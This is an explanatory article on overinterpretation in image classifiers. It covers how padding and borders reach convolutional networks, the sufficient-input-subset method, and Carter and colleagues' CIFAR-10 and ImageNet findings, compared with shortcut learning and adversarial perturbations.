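# Overinterpretation in image classifiers: what reliance on padding and borders shows about adversarial findings

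## How image borders and padding reach a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a class to a picture, such as "horse" or "aeroplane", usually with a confidence score. Most experiments on image borders use convolutional neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. The network can therefore learn to use any pattern that goes with the label, even one outside the object and at the very edge of the image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise as that class.

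Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet has millions of photographs, and the version used for most published classifiers has 1,000 classes. PASCAL VOC consists of Flickr photographs labelled for twenty kinds of object. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, notes that one photograph may show several of them.

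### Making a photograph fit

CIFAR-10 images are already small squares. Ordinary photographs come in many shapes, but a typical ImageNet network expects a square of fixed size, such as 224×224 or 299×299 pixels, so software has to change the photograph first. It can stretch the picture into a square, cut a square out of it, or shrink it until the longest side fits and fill the leftover space with extra pixels, which is called input padding.

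Stretching distorts the content, sometimes badly. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports that stretching images from a handheld ultrasound probe squeezed the head by a factor of about 2.3 along one axis, in a task that requires measuring the head.

Cropping removes a photograph's margins without distorting the rest. The documentation for *resnet50*, a common ImageNet network in the widely used PyTorch library, gives the usual recipe: scaling the photograph to 256 pixels, then cutting out the central 224×224. PyTorch applies the 256 to the shorter side, so a 500×375 landscape photograph shrinks to 341×256 and the crop keeps about 57% of its area. This recipe adds no padding to the input, so a result about padding may not apply to ImageNet classifiers in general.

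Padding preserves both the proportions and the margins but adds pixels that no camera recorded. The procedure is often called letterboxing, and *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) gives the formulas. For a photograph $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide and a target square of side $S$, the scale factor is $r = S/\max(H, W)$. The band above the picture is $\lfloor (S - rH)/2 \rfloor$ rows deep, and the band to its left is $\lfloor (S - rW)/2 \rfloor$ columns wide.

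In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) scaled PASCAL VOC photographs to 256 pixels on the longest side, padded them to 256×256 and cropped the central 227×227. Scaling the same 500×375 photograph by 256/500 = 0.512 makes it 256 pixels wide and 192 high. This is 64 rows short of a square, so the software adds 32 rows above and 32 below, and padding makes up 25% of the 256×256 image.

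The crop then removes 29 rows and 29 columns, 14 or 15 from each side. Because the padding lies only at the top and bottom, the removed rows are all padding and the removed columns all come from the photograph. The network receives all 192 of the photograph's rows, 227 of its 256 columns, and 35 rows of padding, which make up about 15% of the input. During training, Lapuschkin and colleagues also cropped at the four corners, which again leaves 35 padded rows, but with 32 on one side and 3 on the other.

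A portrait photograph has bands at the left and right, and a square photograph has none. The position and width of the padding therefore indicate the shape of the original photograph, whatever the padding contains.

Fields differ in whether they pad or resize images, and their reasons vary. *Diabetic Retinopathy Classification using Downscaling Algorithms and Deep Learning* (2026) pads retina photographs with zeros to 600×600 because stretching would change their proportions. *Streak detection in the VST/OmegaCAM archive using deep learning* (2026) compared stretching with two padding schemes for fitting telescope images to a square input, and padding at the sides worked best. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), plain resizing worked more reliably than padding for plankton images. In *Charm* (2025), a paper on judging how attractive photographs are,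 padding gave worse results than the standard method.

Papers often don't report how images were fitted to the network's input shape. *Cross-Device Transfer* calls this method "a free parameter that is seldom reported", and PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* page warns that there is "no standard way" to preprocess images and that a mismatch with training can produce wrong outputs. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) showed that cropping alone can change a well-known ImageNet network's prediction. According to the paper, the differences are likely to be larger for images whose margins carry meaning. Two papers can therefore report the same network and dataset even though the network received images with quite different borders.

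### What goes into the padding

The software also needs a rule for the values of the new pixels. The documentation for PyTorch's *Pad* function lists four. A fifth, wrapping around, is more common inside networks than in preprocessing. The table shows the result of using each rule to add two pixels to each end of a row with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Fill | Result | Appearance around a photograph |
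|---|---|---|
| Constant, here zero | 0 0 1 2 3 4 0 0 | A flat band, black unless the user picks another colour |
| Copied edge | 1 1 1 2 3 4 4 4 | Stripes that continue the outermost pixels |
| Mirrored, without repeating the edge pixel | 3 2 1 2 3 4 3 2 | A reflection of the nearby content |
| Mirrored, with the edge pixel repeated | 2 1 1 2 3 4 4 3 | Nearly the same reflection, shifted by one pixel |
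| Wrapped around | 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 | Content from the opposite side of the picture |

A constant fill gives every photograph of the same shape the same band, while with the other fills the band depends on the photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues copied the edge pixels, so a photograph with clear sky along its top edge got a smooth blue band there, and one with branches along its top edge got vertical stripes. They later tried other ways of making the images square, including mirroring, a uniform sky blue, a random colour and random noise.

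### Why black is not zero

A colour pixel is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Before the network receives them, software usually normalises each number by dividing it by 255, subtracting the training-set average for that colour, and dividing by the standard deviation. For ImageNet, the averages are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225.

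After normalisation, black becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.1, in the red channel, about −2.0 in green and about −1.8 in blue. A normalised value of zero in all three channels is the average colour, a slightly warm grey of roughly 124, 116 and 104 on the original 0–255 scale.

"Zero padding" can thus mean two things, depending on whether the zeros are added before or after normalisation. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) pads pictures of letters with black and then normalises them, so the network receives a band of values near −2, at the low end of its input range. Adding the zeros after normalisation would have produced a grey band instead. Although this grey is the average colour, few natural photographs contain a perfectly flat strip of it.

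### Inside the network

The network's basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3×3 for each colour channel. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the whole image with the same weights, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs, whether in a horse's mane or in the padding.

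The choice of fill for the padding determines whether the network receives a long, straight, artificial edge where the padding meets the photograph. A filter that subtracts the row above from the row below gives zero on a flat surface. Where a black band, with values near −2, meets a bright sky, with values near +2, the filter gives about 4 along the whole width of the photograph, which is as strong an edge as most pictures contain. If the padding instead copies the edge pixels, the rows on either side of the seam are identical and the filter gives zero.

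A 3×3 filter centred on an outermost pixel extends past the edge of the image. If the network skipped those positions, a 227×227 input would yield a 225×225 output, and the output would shrink further with each layer. Most networks avoid this with convolutional padding, a ring of extra values around the input of each convolution. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, explain that the ring is usually $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ values wide for a filter of width $k$, which is one value for a 3×3 filter. The ring can be filled in the same ways as padding around a photograph, and most image classifiers since 2012 have used zeros. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zeros can also give the network information about position, and more of it than the other common fills do.

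Between convolutions, pooling shrinks the result by replacing each small block of values, say 2×2, with their maximum or average. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, each remaining number depends on a large part of the input, so padding values can influence numbers that depend mostly on the middle of the photograph.

The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each class $c$. A function called softmax usually turns the scores into class probabilities that add up to one:

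$$f_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the input image and $f_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$. The denominator includes every class, so the probability of "horse" can fall because the score for "aeroplane" rose, even if the score for "horse" did not change. When an experiment changes the border and checks whether the predicted class changes, the new border may have added evidence for another class without removing any for the old one. The PASCAL VOC network of Lapuschkin and colleagues scores each of the twenty classes separately, without a softmax, because a photograph may contain both a horse and a person.

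### Three things that go by the name "border"

Border pixels are the outermost pixels of the original photograph, so they can carry information about the class even without preprocessing. In the data used in *Seeing Why* (2026), a study of quantum and optical image classifiers, the leopard pictures had a dark top row, with a mean brightness of 50 against 88 one row lower and 150 for the other classes. Replacing the outer two pixels on every side of each picture with that picture's own average cut one model's accuracy on leopards to 10% and its overall accuracy from 62% to 47%. The remedy was to trim 4% off every side and retrain.

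Preprocessing adds input padding outside the photograph's edges once, before the network runs, and anyone can inspect it by saving the prepared image to a file. Convolutional padding never appears in an image file. The network adds it at each convolution, even when the photograph was already square and needed no input padding.

The worked example contains all of these, in different places. About 18 rows of input padding separate the top row of the photograph from the top edge of the 227×227 input. At the left and right, the photograph reaches the edge of the input, but the crop has removed its original border. The first convolution adds its own ring of padding around the whole input. Blanking the outermost pixels of this input therefore deletes padding at the top and bottom, but part of the scene at the sides.

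Border pixels also make up a larger share of a small image than of a large one. A one-pixel ring is 12% of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image and under 2% of a 224×224 image.

### Ways of testing a region

Masking replaces pixels with a filler value to remove their information. Carter and colleagues used the dataset average, which is zero after normalisation, because they presumed it to be the least informative value to a trained classifier. A researcher can mask the border to see whether the classifier's answer stays the same, or mask everything else to see whether the border alone is enough to produce that answer.

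An attribution map scores how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, without changing the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute theirs by working backwards from the output through the layers. At each step, they divide the score among the inputs that produced it, so the pixel scores add up to the prediction. The result looks like a heat map laid over the picture.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, found by optimisation, that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the usual form, which Gavrikov and Keuper write out, the attacker searches for a nearby image $x'$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

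$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(F(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

$F$ is the model, $y$ the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of error and $\epsilon$ the limit on the size of the change. One of their settings allows each colour value to move by at most 8 steps out of 255, anywhere in the image. An attacker can also limit where the changes are made instead of how large they are, for example by altering only the padding around the photograph.

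Suppose somebody does this to the 35 padded rows of the worked example, and the answer changes from "horse" to "aeroplane". The change shows sensitivity, meaning that the model's output responds when the values in the band change. It doesn't show whether the model relied on the band for its original answer, where reliance means using a region's natural variation to make ordinary predictions. If the pipeline always pads with black, the values in the band never varied in ordinary use, so the model could have relied only on the band's width and position. The test also doesn't show whether the band would be enough for a confident "aeroplane" with the photograph masked.

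## What overinterpretation means

An image classifier overinterprets when a region of an image is enough for a confident answer with the rest masked, even though the region contains "no semantically salient features", as Carter and colleagues put it in their definition. In their experiments, they turn this definition into four conditions.

The model's confidence in the class must still reach a preset threshold when everything outside the region is masked. The threshold is 99% in the main CIFAR-10 examples and 90% for ImageNet. The pixels in the region must keep their original colours, and people must find nothing salient in them. The researchers checked salience by asking four participants to sort heavily masked CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten classes. The pattern must also generalise to test data. To check this, the researchers trained new networks on only the retained pixels of the training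 images and tested them on the retained pixels of the test images.

The one-sentence definition leaves out generalisation, which helps distinguish a pattern in the dataset from a quirk of one network. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a score of 99% on a scatter of pixels could be such a quirk. If a second network can learn the classes from such pixels and then classify new images correctly, Carter and colleagues take the pattern to be a real regularity of the dataset. Brandon Carter, the lead author, calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem" in *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a news article from MIT EECS, at his own university.

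A researcher can check confidence and pixel values on a single photograph, but generalisation applies only to a whole dataset, and recognition depends on the viewer. Saying that a network overinterprets one picture is therefore shorthand for a claim about many pictures.

### Finding a sufficient set of pixels

The search for such regions uses sufficient input subsets (SIS), which Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed as a way of explaining a model's decisions. An SIS is a set of pixels $S$ that satisfies

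$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f_c(x_{S'}) < \tau \ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S$$

Here $x_S$ is the image $x$ with every pixel outside $S$ masked, $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The second part makes $S$ minimal, meaning that removing any of its pixels would bring the probability below $\tau$. Another SIS of the same image may have fewer pixels.

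The formula has no term for what the pixels depict, so it works just as well for text. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applies it to models of program code. Human judgement comes in only when somebody looks at $S$ afterwards.

Checking every subset is out of the question, since a 32×32 image has about $10^{308}$ of them. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that closely related problems are intractable, so practical methods approximate. The method from 2018, called backward selection, has four steps:

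1. Starting from the full image, mask each remaining pixel by itself, run the model and note the confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
3. Repeat until no pixel is left, keeping a record of the order.
4. Go back to the fully masked image and restore pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels are the SIS.

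Masking is worth continuing after the confidence has dropped below $\tau$ because confidence can fall and then recover as more pixels disappear. Kelly and Chockler give an example of such reversals in ResNet50. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird is enough for the model to classify it as "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

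Backward selection always returns a set of pixels that reaches the confidence threshold $\tau$, and removing any single pixel from that set would bring the confidence back below $\tau$. This is because the confidence was still too low just before the search restored the final pixel. Of the pixels in the set, that one lowered the confidence least when removed, so removing any other would leave the confidence as low or lower. The guarantee doesn't extend to removing several pixels together, so Carter and colleagues described the minimality as approximate in 2018.

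For an image with $p$ pixels, the first round takes $p$ runs of the model, the next takes $p-1$, and so on, for a total of $p(p+1)/2$. A CIFAR-10 image needs 524,800 runs, which took Carter and colleagues between 30 and 60 seconds. Their ImageNet network takes inputs of 299×299 = 89,401 pixels, so finding a single SIS would need about four billion runs.

For ImageNet they therefore replaced trial and error with a gradient, in a method called Batched Gradient SIS. Let $M$ be a mask with a 1 for every masked pixel and a 0 for every other, so that the model receives $x \odot (1-M)$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. One pass forwards and one backwards through the network give

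$$\nabla_M f_c(x \odot (1-M))$$

The gradient contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the model's confidence would change if that pixel faded towards the mask. A strongly negative number means that the pixel currently supports the answer. Masking a pixel should do little harm if its number is near zero, and should raise the confidence if its number is positive.

The method masks the $k$ pixels with the largest gradient values, recomputes the gradient and repeats. It then restores whole blocks of pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. For an image with $p$ pixels, this takes about $p/k$ gradient computations. With $k = 100$, an ImageNet image takes 895, and a batch of 32 images took one or two minutes.

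The faster algorithm may keep pixels that the final set doesn't need. It uses a gradient to estimate the effect of masking, but a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and masking is a large one. It also adds and removes pixels in blocks. The final set is still sufficient, because the algorithm checks it by running the model on it.

### Sufficient but not necessary

In a simple example, a classifier for a single class takes four pixels as input. Pixels A and B lie on the object, and C and D lie on the border. The classifier starts from a bias of −1, adds 3 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D, and turns the total $z$ into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A masked pixel adds nothing. The confidence threshold is $\tau = 0.9$, which requires $z$ to be at least about 2.2.

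Backward selection masks the pixels in the order D, B, A, C:

| Pixels left | $z$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 9 | 0.9999 |
| A, B, C | 8 | 0.9997 |
| A, C | 6 | 0.998 |
| C | 3 | 0.953 |
| none | −1 | 0.269 |

Restoring C is enough to pass 0.9, so the method returns {C}, a single border pixel.

The classifier also uses the object. With the border masked, A and B together give $z = 4$ and a confidence of 0.982. Neither passes 0.9 alone, so {A, B} is an SIS too. Deleting C from the full image leaves $z = 5$ and a confidence of 0.993, so C isn't necessary for the prediction. The confidence drops below the threshold, to 0.881, only if A is deleted too.

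The 2018 procedure would have found both sets. After finding each SIS, it masks those pixels and searches the rest, stopping when the model's confidence on the remaining pixels is below $\tau$. Here the second search returns {A, B}, and the procedure then stops because D alone gives a confidence of only 0.5. For their CIFAR-10 images, though, Carter and colleagues looked for only one SIS per image. With $k = 2$, the batched method would mask B and D together, then A and C, and return {A, C}, which has one more pixel than necessary.

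Real classifiers also have several sufficient sets for the same picture. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) treats this as normal and collects as many sets as its search can find. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers by the small pixel sets that reproduced their answers. For a picture of a seashell, one network's set was in a completely different part of the image from the others'. They do not claim that such a set is the only information relevant to the model.

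To test whether a region is necessary for a prediction, a researcher has to mask it and keep the rest of the image. Kelly and Chockler call a minimal set of pixels necessary if masking it changes the predicted class, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also treats finding what is sufficient and finding what is necessary as separate problems. Kelly and Chockler's basic notion of sufficiency has no confidence threshold, so a set can be sufficient even if the classifier's confidence is very low. For one photograph of a washbasin, their sufficient set produced the right class with 4% confidence, compared with 60% for the whole picture. A set like that would fail the first condition for overinterpretation.

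As Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, sufficiency is also different from sensitivity. A small change to a pixel may strongly affect the output even when other pixels carry the same information. In the toy classifier, by contrast, C alone is sufficient, but dimming it until it adds 3.6 instead of 4 lowers the confidence only from 0.99988 to 0.99982.

One image can't show whether the classifier relies on C. If C added 4 to every image's score, with or without the object, it would be sufficient every time but would never help to tell the images apart.

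### How it differs from related failures

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules a network might learn by the kinds of test pictures they work on. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. A rule that fits only the training pictures fails on new ones from the same source. A rule based on position works on these new pictures but does no better than chance when the shapes change positions. A rule based on shape works in both cases.

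Overfitting, where a rule fits only the training pictures, shows up in ordinary test accuracy. Overinterpretation doesn't, because by definition it relies on patterns that generalise to the test data. A shortcut, such as a rule based on position, works on a benchmark but fails where the benchmark's regularities are absent. Overinterpretation and shortcuts can overlap, but some shortcuts rely on things anyone can see, such as the grass behind a cow, and a pattern that nobody can see might keep working in new surroundings, in which case it isn't a shortcut.

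Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues, and researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found networks that relied on source tags and artificial padding in this way. Carter and colleagues distinguish these findings from their own because people can interpret a tag or a band of padding, but not the pixel sets in their experiments. On this strict reading, a network that uses padding is not overinterpreting. The one-sentence definition is broader. A band of padding contains no feature of a horse or an aeroplane, so finding strong evidence for either class there would count as overinterpretation.

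Texture bias differs from overinterpretation. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The skin texture is part of what an elephant looks like, and people can see it, but the networks give it too much weight and shape too little.

An adversarial perturbation changes pixels, whereas an SIS keeps some of them unchanged. Fooling images don't need a photograph. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) start from a blank canvas and raise a classifier's confidence in a chosen class by altering about 2% of the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may result partly from shortcut learning, since the tiny changes alter patterns that are highly predictive but invisible to people.

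The condition that pixels be unmodified separates these cases less cleanly than it seems to, because choosing which pixels to keep can itself be an attack. The retained pixels are genuine, but the search selects them, and no camera would produce the masked image. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports a test of the gradient search on vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a set of patches. The test used four random ImageNet photographs and five random classes, including "shovel" and "gibbon". For every combination, the search found a subset of the photograph's own pixels that the model assigned to the chosen class with over 90% confidence.

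Carter and colleagues have a partial answer. They search only for subsets of pixels that the model confidently assigns to the class it predicts from the full image, and they test whether the pattern generalises, which the transformer experiment did not. But if a photograph contains such a subset for almost any class, finding one for the predicted class is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

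### Three senses of "irrelevant"

People call the background or border of an image irrelevant in at least three senses. It may be meaningless to a person, have no causal tie to the label, or be absent where the model will be used. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines spurious features by two properties. They are nonessential, like background or texture, and their link with the label tends to change when the data change.

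In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined how 287 papers explain what makes a correlation spurious. Only 12 used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. Among the papers, 126 judged a correlation by whether it generalises, 104 by its relevance to the task and 53 by its resemblance to human judgement. Some papers used more than one test.

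These tests can give different results. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon drives both the tide and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, yet a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness as long as there is a moon.

Imagining an edit to an image is one way to test whether part of it is causally tied to the label. Replacing a panda with a cow should change the label, but replacing the bamboo behind it should not. The background is irrelevant by this test in all of the following cases, but the cases differ in other ways.

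| Evidence | What a person would make of it | Why it goes with the label | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler beside a skin lesion | A ruler, with no sign of disease | Doctors had put rulers beside lesions they already suspected | Photographs taken before any doctor has looked |
| Bamboo behind a panda | A plant, and a fair hint of "panda" | Pandas live among bamboo and eat it | A panda on snow, or bamboo with no panda |
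| Plate under a pizza | A plate that could hold many foods | People serve pizza on round plates | A pizza in a box, or a pie on a plate |
| Sky around an aeroplane | A hint that fits birds as well | Photographers often catch aeroplanes in flight | An aeroplane in a hangar |

Carter and colleagues open their paper with the ruler example, but it fits only the broader reading of their definition, because people can recognise a ruler but can't recognise cancer in it. If the clinic's doctors keep using rulers, the model may stay accurate there, but mostly because a ruler shows that the doctors already suspected cancer.

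Reliance on bamboo is harder to call overinterpretation, because someone who saw only the plant might well guess "panda". In the experiment, the SIS for a panda photograph included pixels from the bamboo, but the picture looked like nonsense once everything outside the SIS was masked. The judgement therefore depends on whether the person sees the bamboo in the full photograph or only the unmasked pixels.

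The plate is a clearer case, because it suggests food in general and the classifier answered "pizza". As for sky, the same researchers suggest that colour may explain why people did somewhat better than chance on heavily masked pictures, since blue is a clue to an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. That may justify a slight preference for "aeroplane", but hardly 99% confidence.

Whether a cue is absent in deployment depends on the deployment in question. Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely specify which deployment they mean, and that no rule can generalise to every possible set of images. The dark top row in the leopard pictures described earlier would be a reliable cue on more pictures from the same source, but useless on pictures without it.

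### Whether dependence on human recognition is a defect

A definition that depends on what people recognise will give different results for different people. Bell and Wang point to research showing that visual perception varies between societies, and that most psychological studies draw on a narrow range of them. They also argue that a dataset's list of labels shapes what counts as relevant. One ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" shows a person holding up the fish. The person counts as background because the dataset has a class for tench but none for anglers.

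The participants in the masking test saw no example images beforehand, while the networks had learned from 50,000. With practice, some people might learn to classify images from the scattered pixels. The same pattern would then no longer count as overinterpretation, even though the network hadn't changed.

Agreement with people is also not always the goal. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance. Suppose a classifier detects a disease from a faint pattern in the tissue that no doctor has noticed, and the disease causes the pattern. The classifier could meet all four conditions even though it relies on a real sign of the disease.

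The definition of overinterpretation can therefore depend on people when the term is only used to describe a model. It describes a model that relies on evidence its users can't recognise, which makes it hard for them to predict when that evidence will fail. This dependence becomes a defect when the term is used to judge the model, because showing that the model is wrong to use a pattern also requires an argument that the pattern has no causal link to the label or will be absent when the model is used.

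Carter and colleagues keep human expectations out of the search for rationales. They "do not want to bias extracted rationales towards human visual priors", meaning that the method should not favour pixels because they look sensible. If a model relied on nonsensical patterns, an explanation method that preferred recognisable objects would hide the problem and falsely reassure users. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes classifiers in words, applies the same principle. If a classifier associates its "space bar" class with typing at a keyboard, a description that mentions typing is accurate, even though it departs from the class's intended meaning.

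This is a good reason to leave human taste out of the search, but Carter and colleagues also say that their method faithfully reports the features a model uses. For the toy classifier, the method correctly identifies {C} as sufficient but omits A and B, which support the same answer in the same image.

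## Evidence that a few border pixels are enough for a confident prediction

Carter and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the convolutional networks ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, using CIFAR-10. They trained five copies of each from different random starting weights. For ImageNet, they used pretrained Inception v3 and ResNet50 models from PyTorch. All five designs date from 2014 to 2016, so the results mostly describe older classifiers.

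### Fifty-one pixels out of 1,024

ResNet18 classified 8,596 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with at least 99% confidence. At the same threshold, the average SIS for these images covered 2.5% of the image, or about 26 pixels. The average was 2.4% for ResNet20 and 2.2% for VGG16.

To measure accuracy across the whole dataset, the researchers instead kept a fixed 5% of the pixels in every image (51 of 1,024), choosing those that backward selection masks last, and set the rest to zero. ResNet18's accuracy was 95.2% on the full test images and 94.8% on the reduced ones, where its average confidence was 1.6 percentage points higher.

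The search preserves the network's original prediction, right or wrong, so the 94.8% shows only that most images contain some set of 51 pixels that reproduces that prediction. With 51 randomly chosen pixels, the network did no better than chance.

New ResNet18 networks trained on only the retained pixels scored 95.0% on the reduced test images, so those pixels carry information about the class. The same networks scored about 21% on full images. Carter and colleagues note in their supplement that full images are very different from these networks' training images, and that the new networks may rely on different features from the original network. The new networks' accuracy on reduced images is therefore weak evidence about what the original network uses.

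The effect also appears outside the original test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer images collected in a similar way, ResNet18 scored 88.9% on full images and 89.4% on subsets containing 5% of the pixels.

### People and other networks on the same pixels

Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They saw each image with 5% of its pixels, then 30%, then 50%, and their average accuracy rose from 19.2% to 40.0% to 68.2%. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on the full images.

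The pixels that were enough for a network were therefore nearly useless to the participants. The format may explain part of the difficulty, since people still got almost a third of the images wrong when they could see half the pixels.

Other networks also classified these subsets poorly, so pixels that are enough for one trained network may not be enough for another. A second ResNet18, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, scored 25.8% on the subsets that the first classified with 94.8% accuracy. ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 are enough to identify the classes, and that the training data do not determine which of them a network learns. A network can learn another network's pattern by training on it, even if their architectures differ, but it doesn't usually learn that pattern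 otherwise.

Carter and colleagues used temperature scaling to check whether overconfidence explained the small sets. This method divides all of a network's scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. The average SIS for ResNet18 grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, and the sets still looked meaningless. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 images still reached 99% confidence.

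The researchers also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarially perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. Earlier research had suggested that such networks use more meaningful features, but this one also classified unrecognisable sets of pixels with at least 99% confidence. The researchers show examples of these pixel sets.

### ImageNet and the border

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels, or about 8,200, to reach 90% confidence. The class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, to 40.0% for "English foxhound".

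Carter and colleagues then took 1,000 random validation images and counted how often each pixel position belonged to the SIS. SIS pixels were concentrated along the image borders. In photographs of a traffic light and a street sign, for example, the SIS consisted of pixels in the sky. They conclude that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds", which is a stronger claim than that background pixels are sufficient for a confident prediction.

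These border pixels are ordinary parts of the scene, not padding, because the software crops the photographs. The map also combines many images, and an SIS that includes border pixels may include interior pixels. The researchers did not test whether a ring of border pixels would be enough for a confident prediction with the whole interior masked.

The choice of search also affects where the pixels lie. Carter and colleagues ran both the exhaustive search and the faster gradient search on CIFAR-10, and the gradient search found sets with many more pixels near the edges. The exhaustive search also put many of ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge, because of how it broke ties. They argue that both searches still find sets that are sufficient for a confident prediction and that people can't interpret.

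This supports the claim of overinterpretation, but not the claim that the network relies on the border. If a network has sets of pixels both at the edges and elsewhere that are each enough for a confident prediction, the map partly reflects which sets the search tends to find. The ImageNet map comes from the gradient search alone. According to the supplement, that search often masked the most salient pixels first, and if it discards the object early, the pixels left at the end must come from elsewhere in the image.

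The table gives accuracy on full images and on subsets of fixed size. For the last column, the researchers trained new networks of the same type on the subsets.

| Network | Pixels kept | Full images | Subsets, original network | Subsets, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% |
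| Inception v3, ImageNet | 10% | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 10% | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% |

ResNet50 is the exception: it lost 31 percentage points of accuracy on the 10% subsets, and still lost about 8 with 20% of the pixels. The paper's claim that ImageNet images can lose 90% of their pixels "with minimal loss of test accuracy" fits Inception v3 much better. The retrained ResNet50 did better than the original on the same subsets, so those pixels held more information about the class than the original network could use.

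Carter and colleagues also applied the gradient search to a vision transformer with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. They show a single example, in which a sparse set of pixels kept the confidence above 90%. A transformer can therefore make a confident prediction from sparse pixels, but one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Mistakes, ensembles and input dropout

Because people classified larger subsets more accurately, Carter and colleagues treat a larger SIS as a sign of less overinterpretation. At every confidence threshold they tried, misclassified CIFAR-10 images had a smaller average SIS than correctly classified ones. The same was true for CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

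The result is surprising because the networks were less confident on the images they got wrong. When confidence starts lower, masking fewer pixels should be enough to bring it down to the threshold, which should leave a larger SIS. The researchers suggest that reliance on small, meaningless patterns may be causing real mistakes.

They tested two ways of reducing the problem. Ensembling averages the scores of several networks, here five with different starting weights. Input dropout sets a random 20% of each image's pixels to zero, both in training and in testing. Both increased the average SIS size, with the following effects on ResNet18's accuracy:

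| Version of ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | Newer images (CIFAR-10.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1% | 77.0% | 90.3% |
| Input dropout | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.3% |

The proposed explanation for the effect of ensembling is that each network responds to a different pattern, so the ensemble is confident only when several patterns are present. The ensemble's SIS does draw on those of its members. It may therefore be larger than theirs because it combines several meaningless patterns, and may still contain nothing a person would recognise.

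Carter and colleagues conjecture that input dropout works by disrupting patterns that depend on a few exact pixels. Input dropout helped considerably on corrupted images but lowered accuracy on both sets of clean images.

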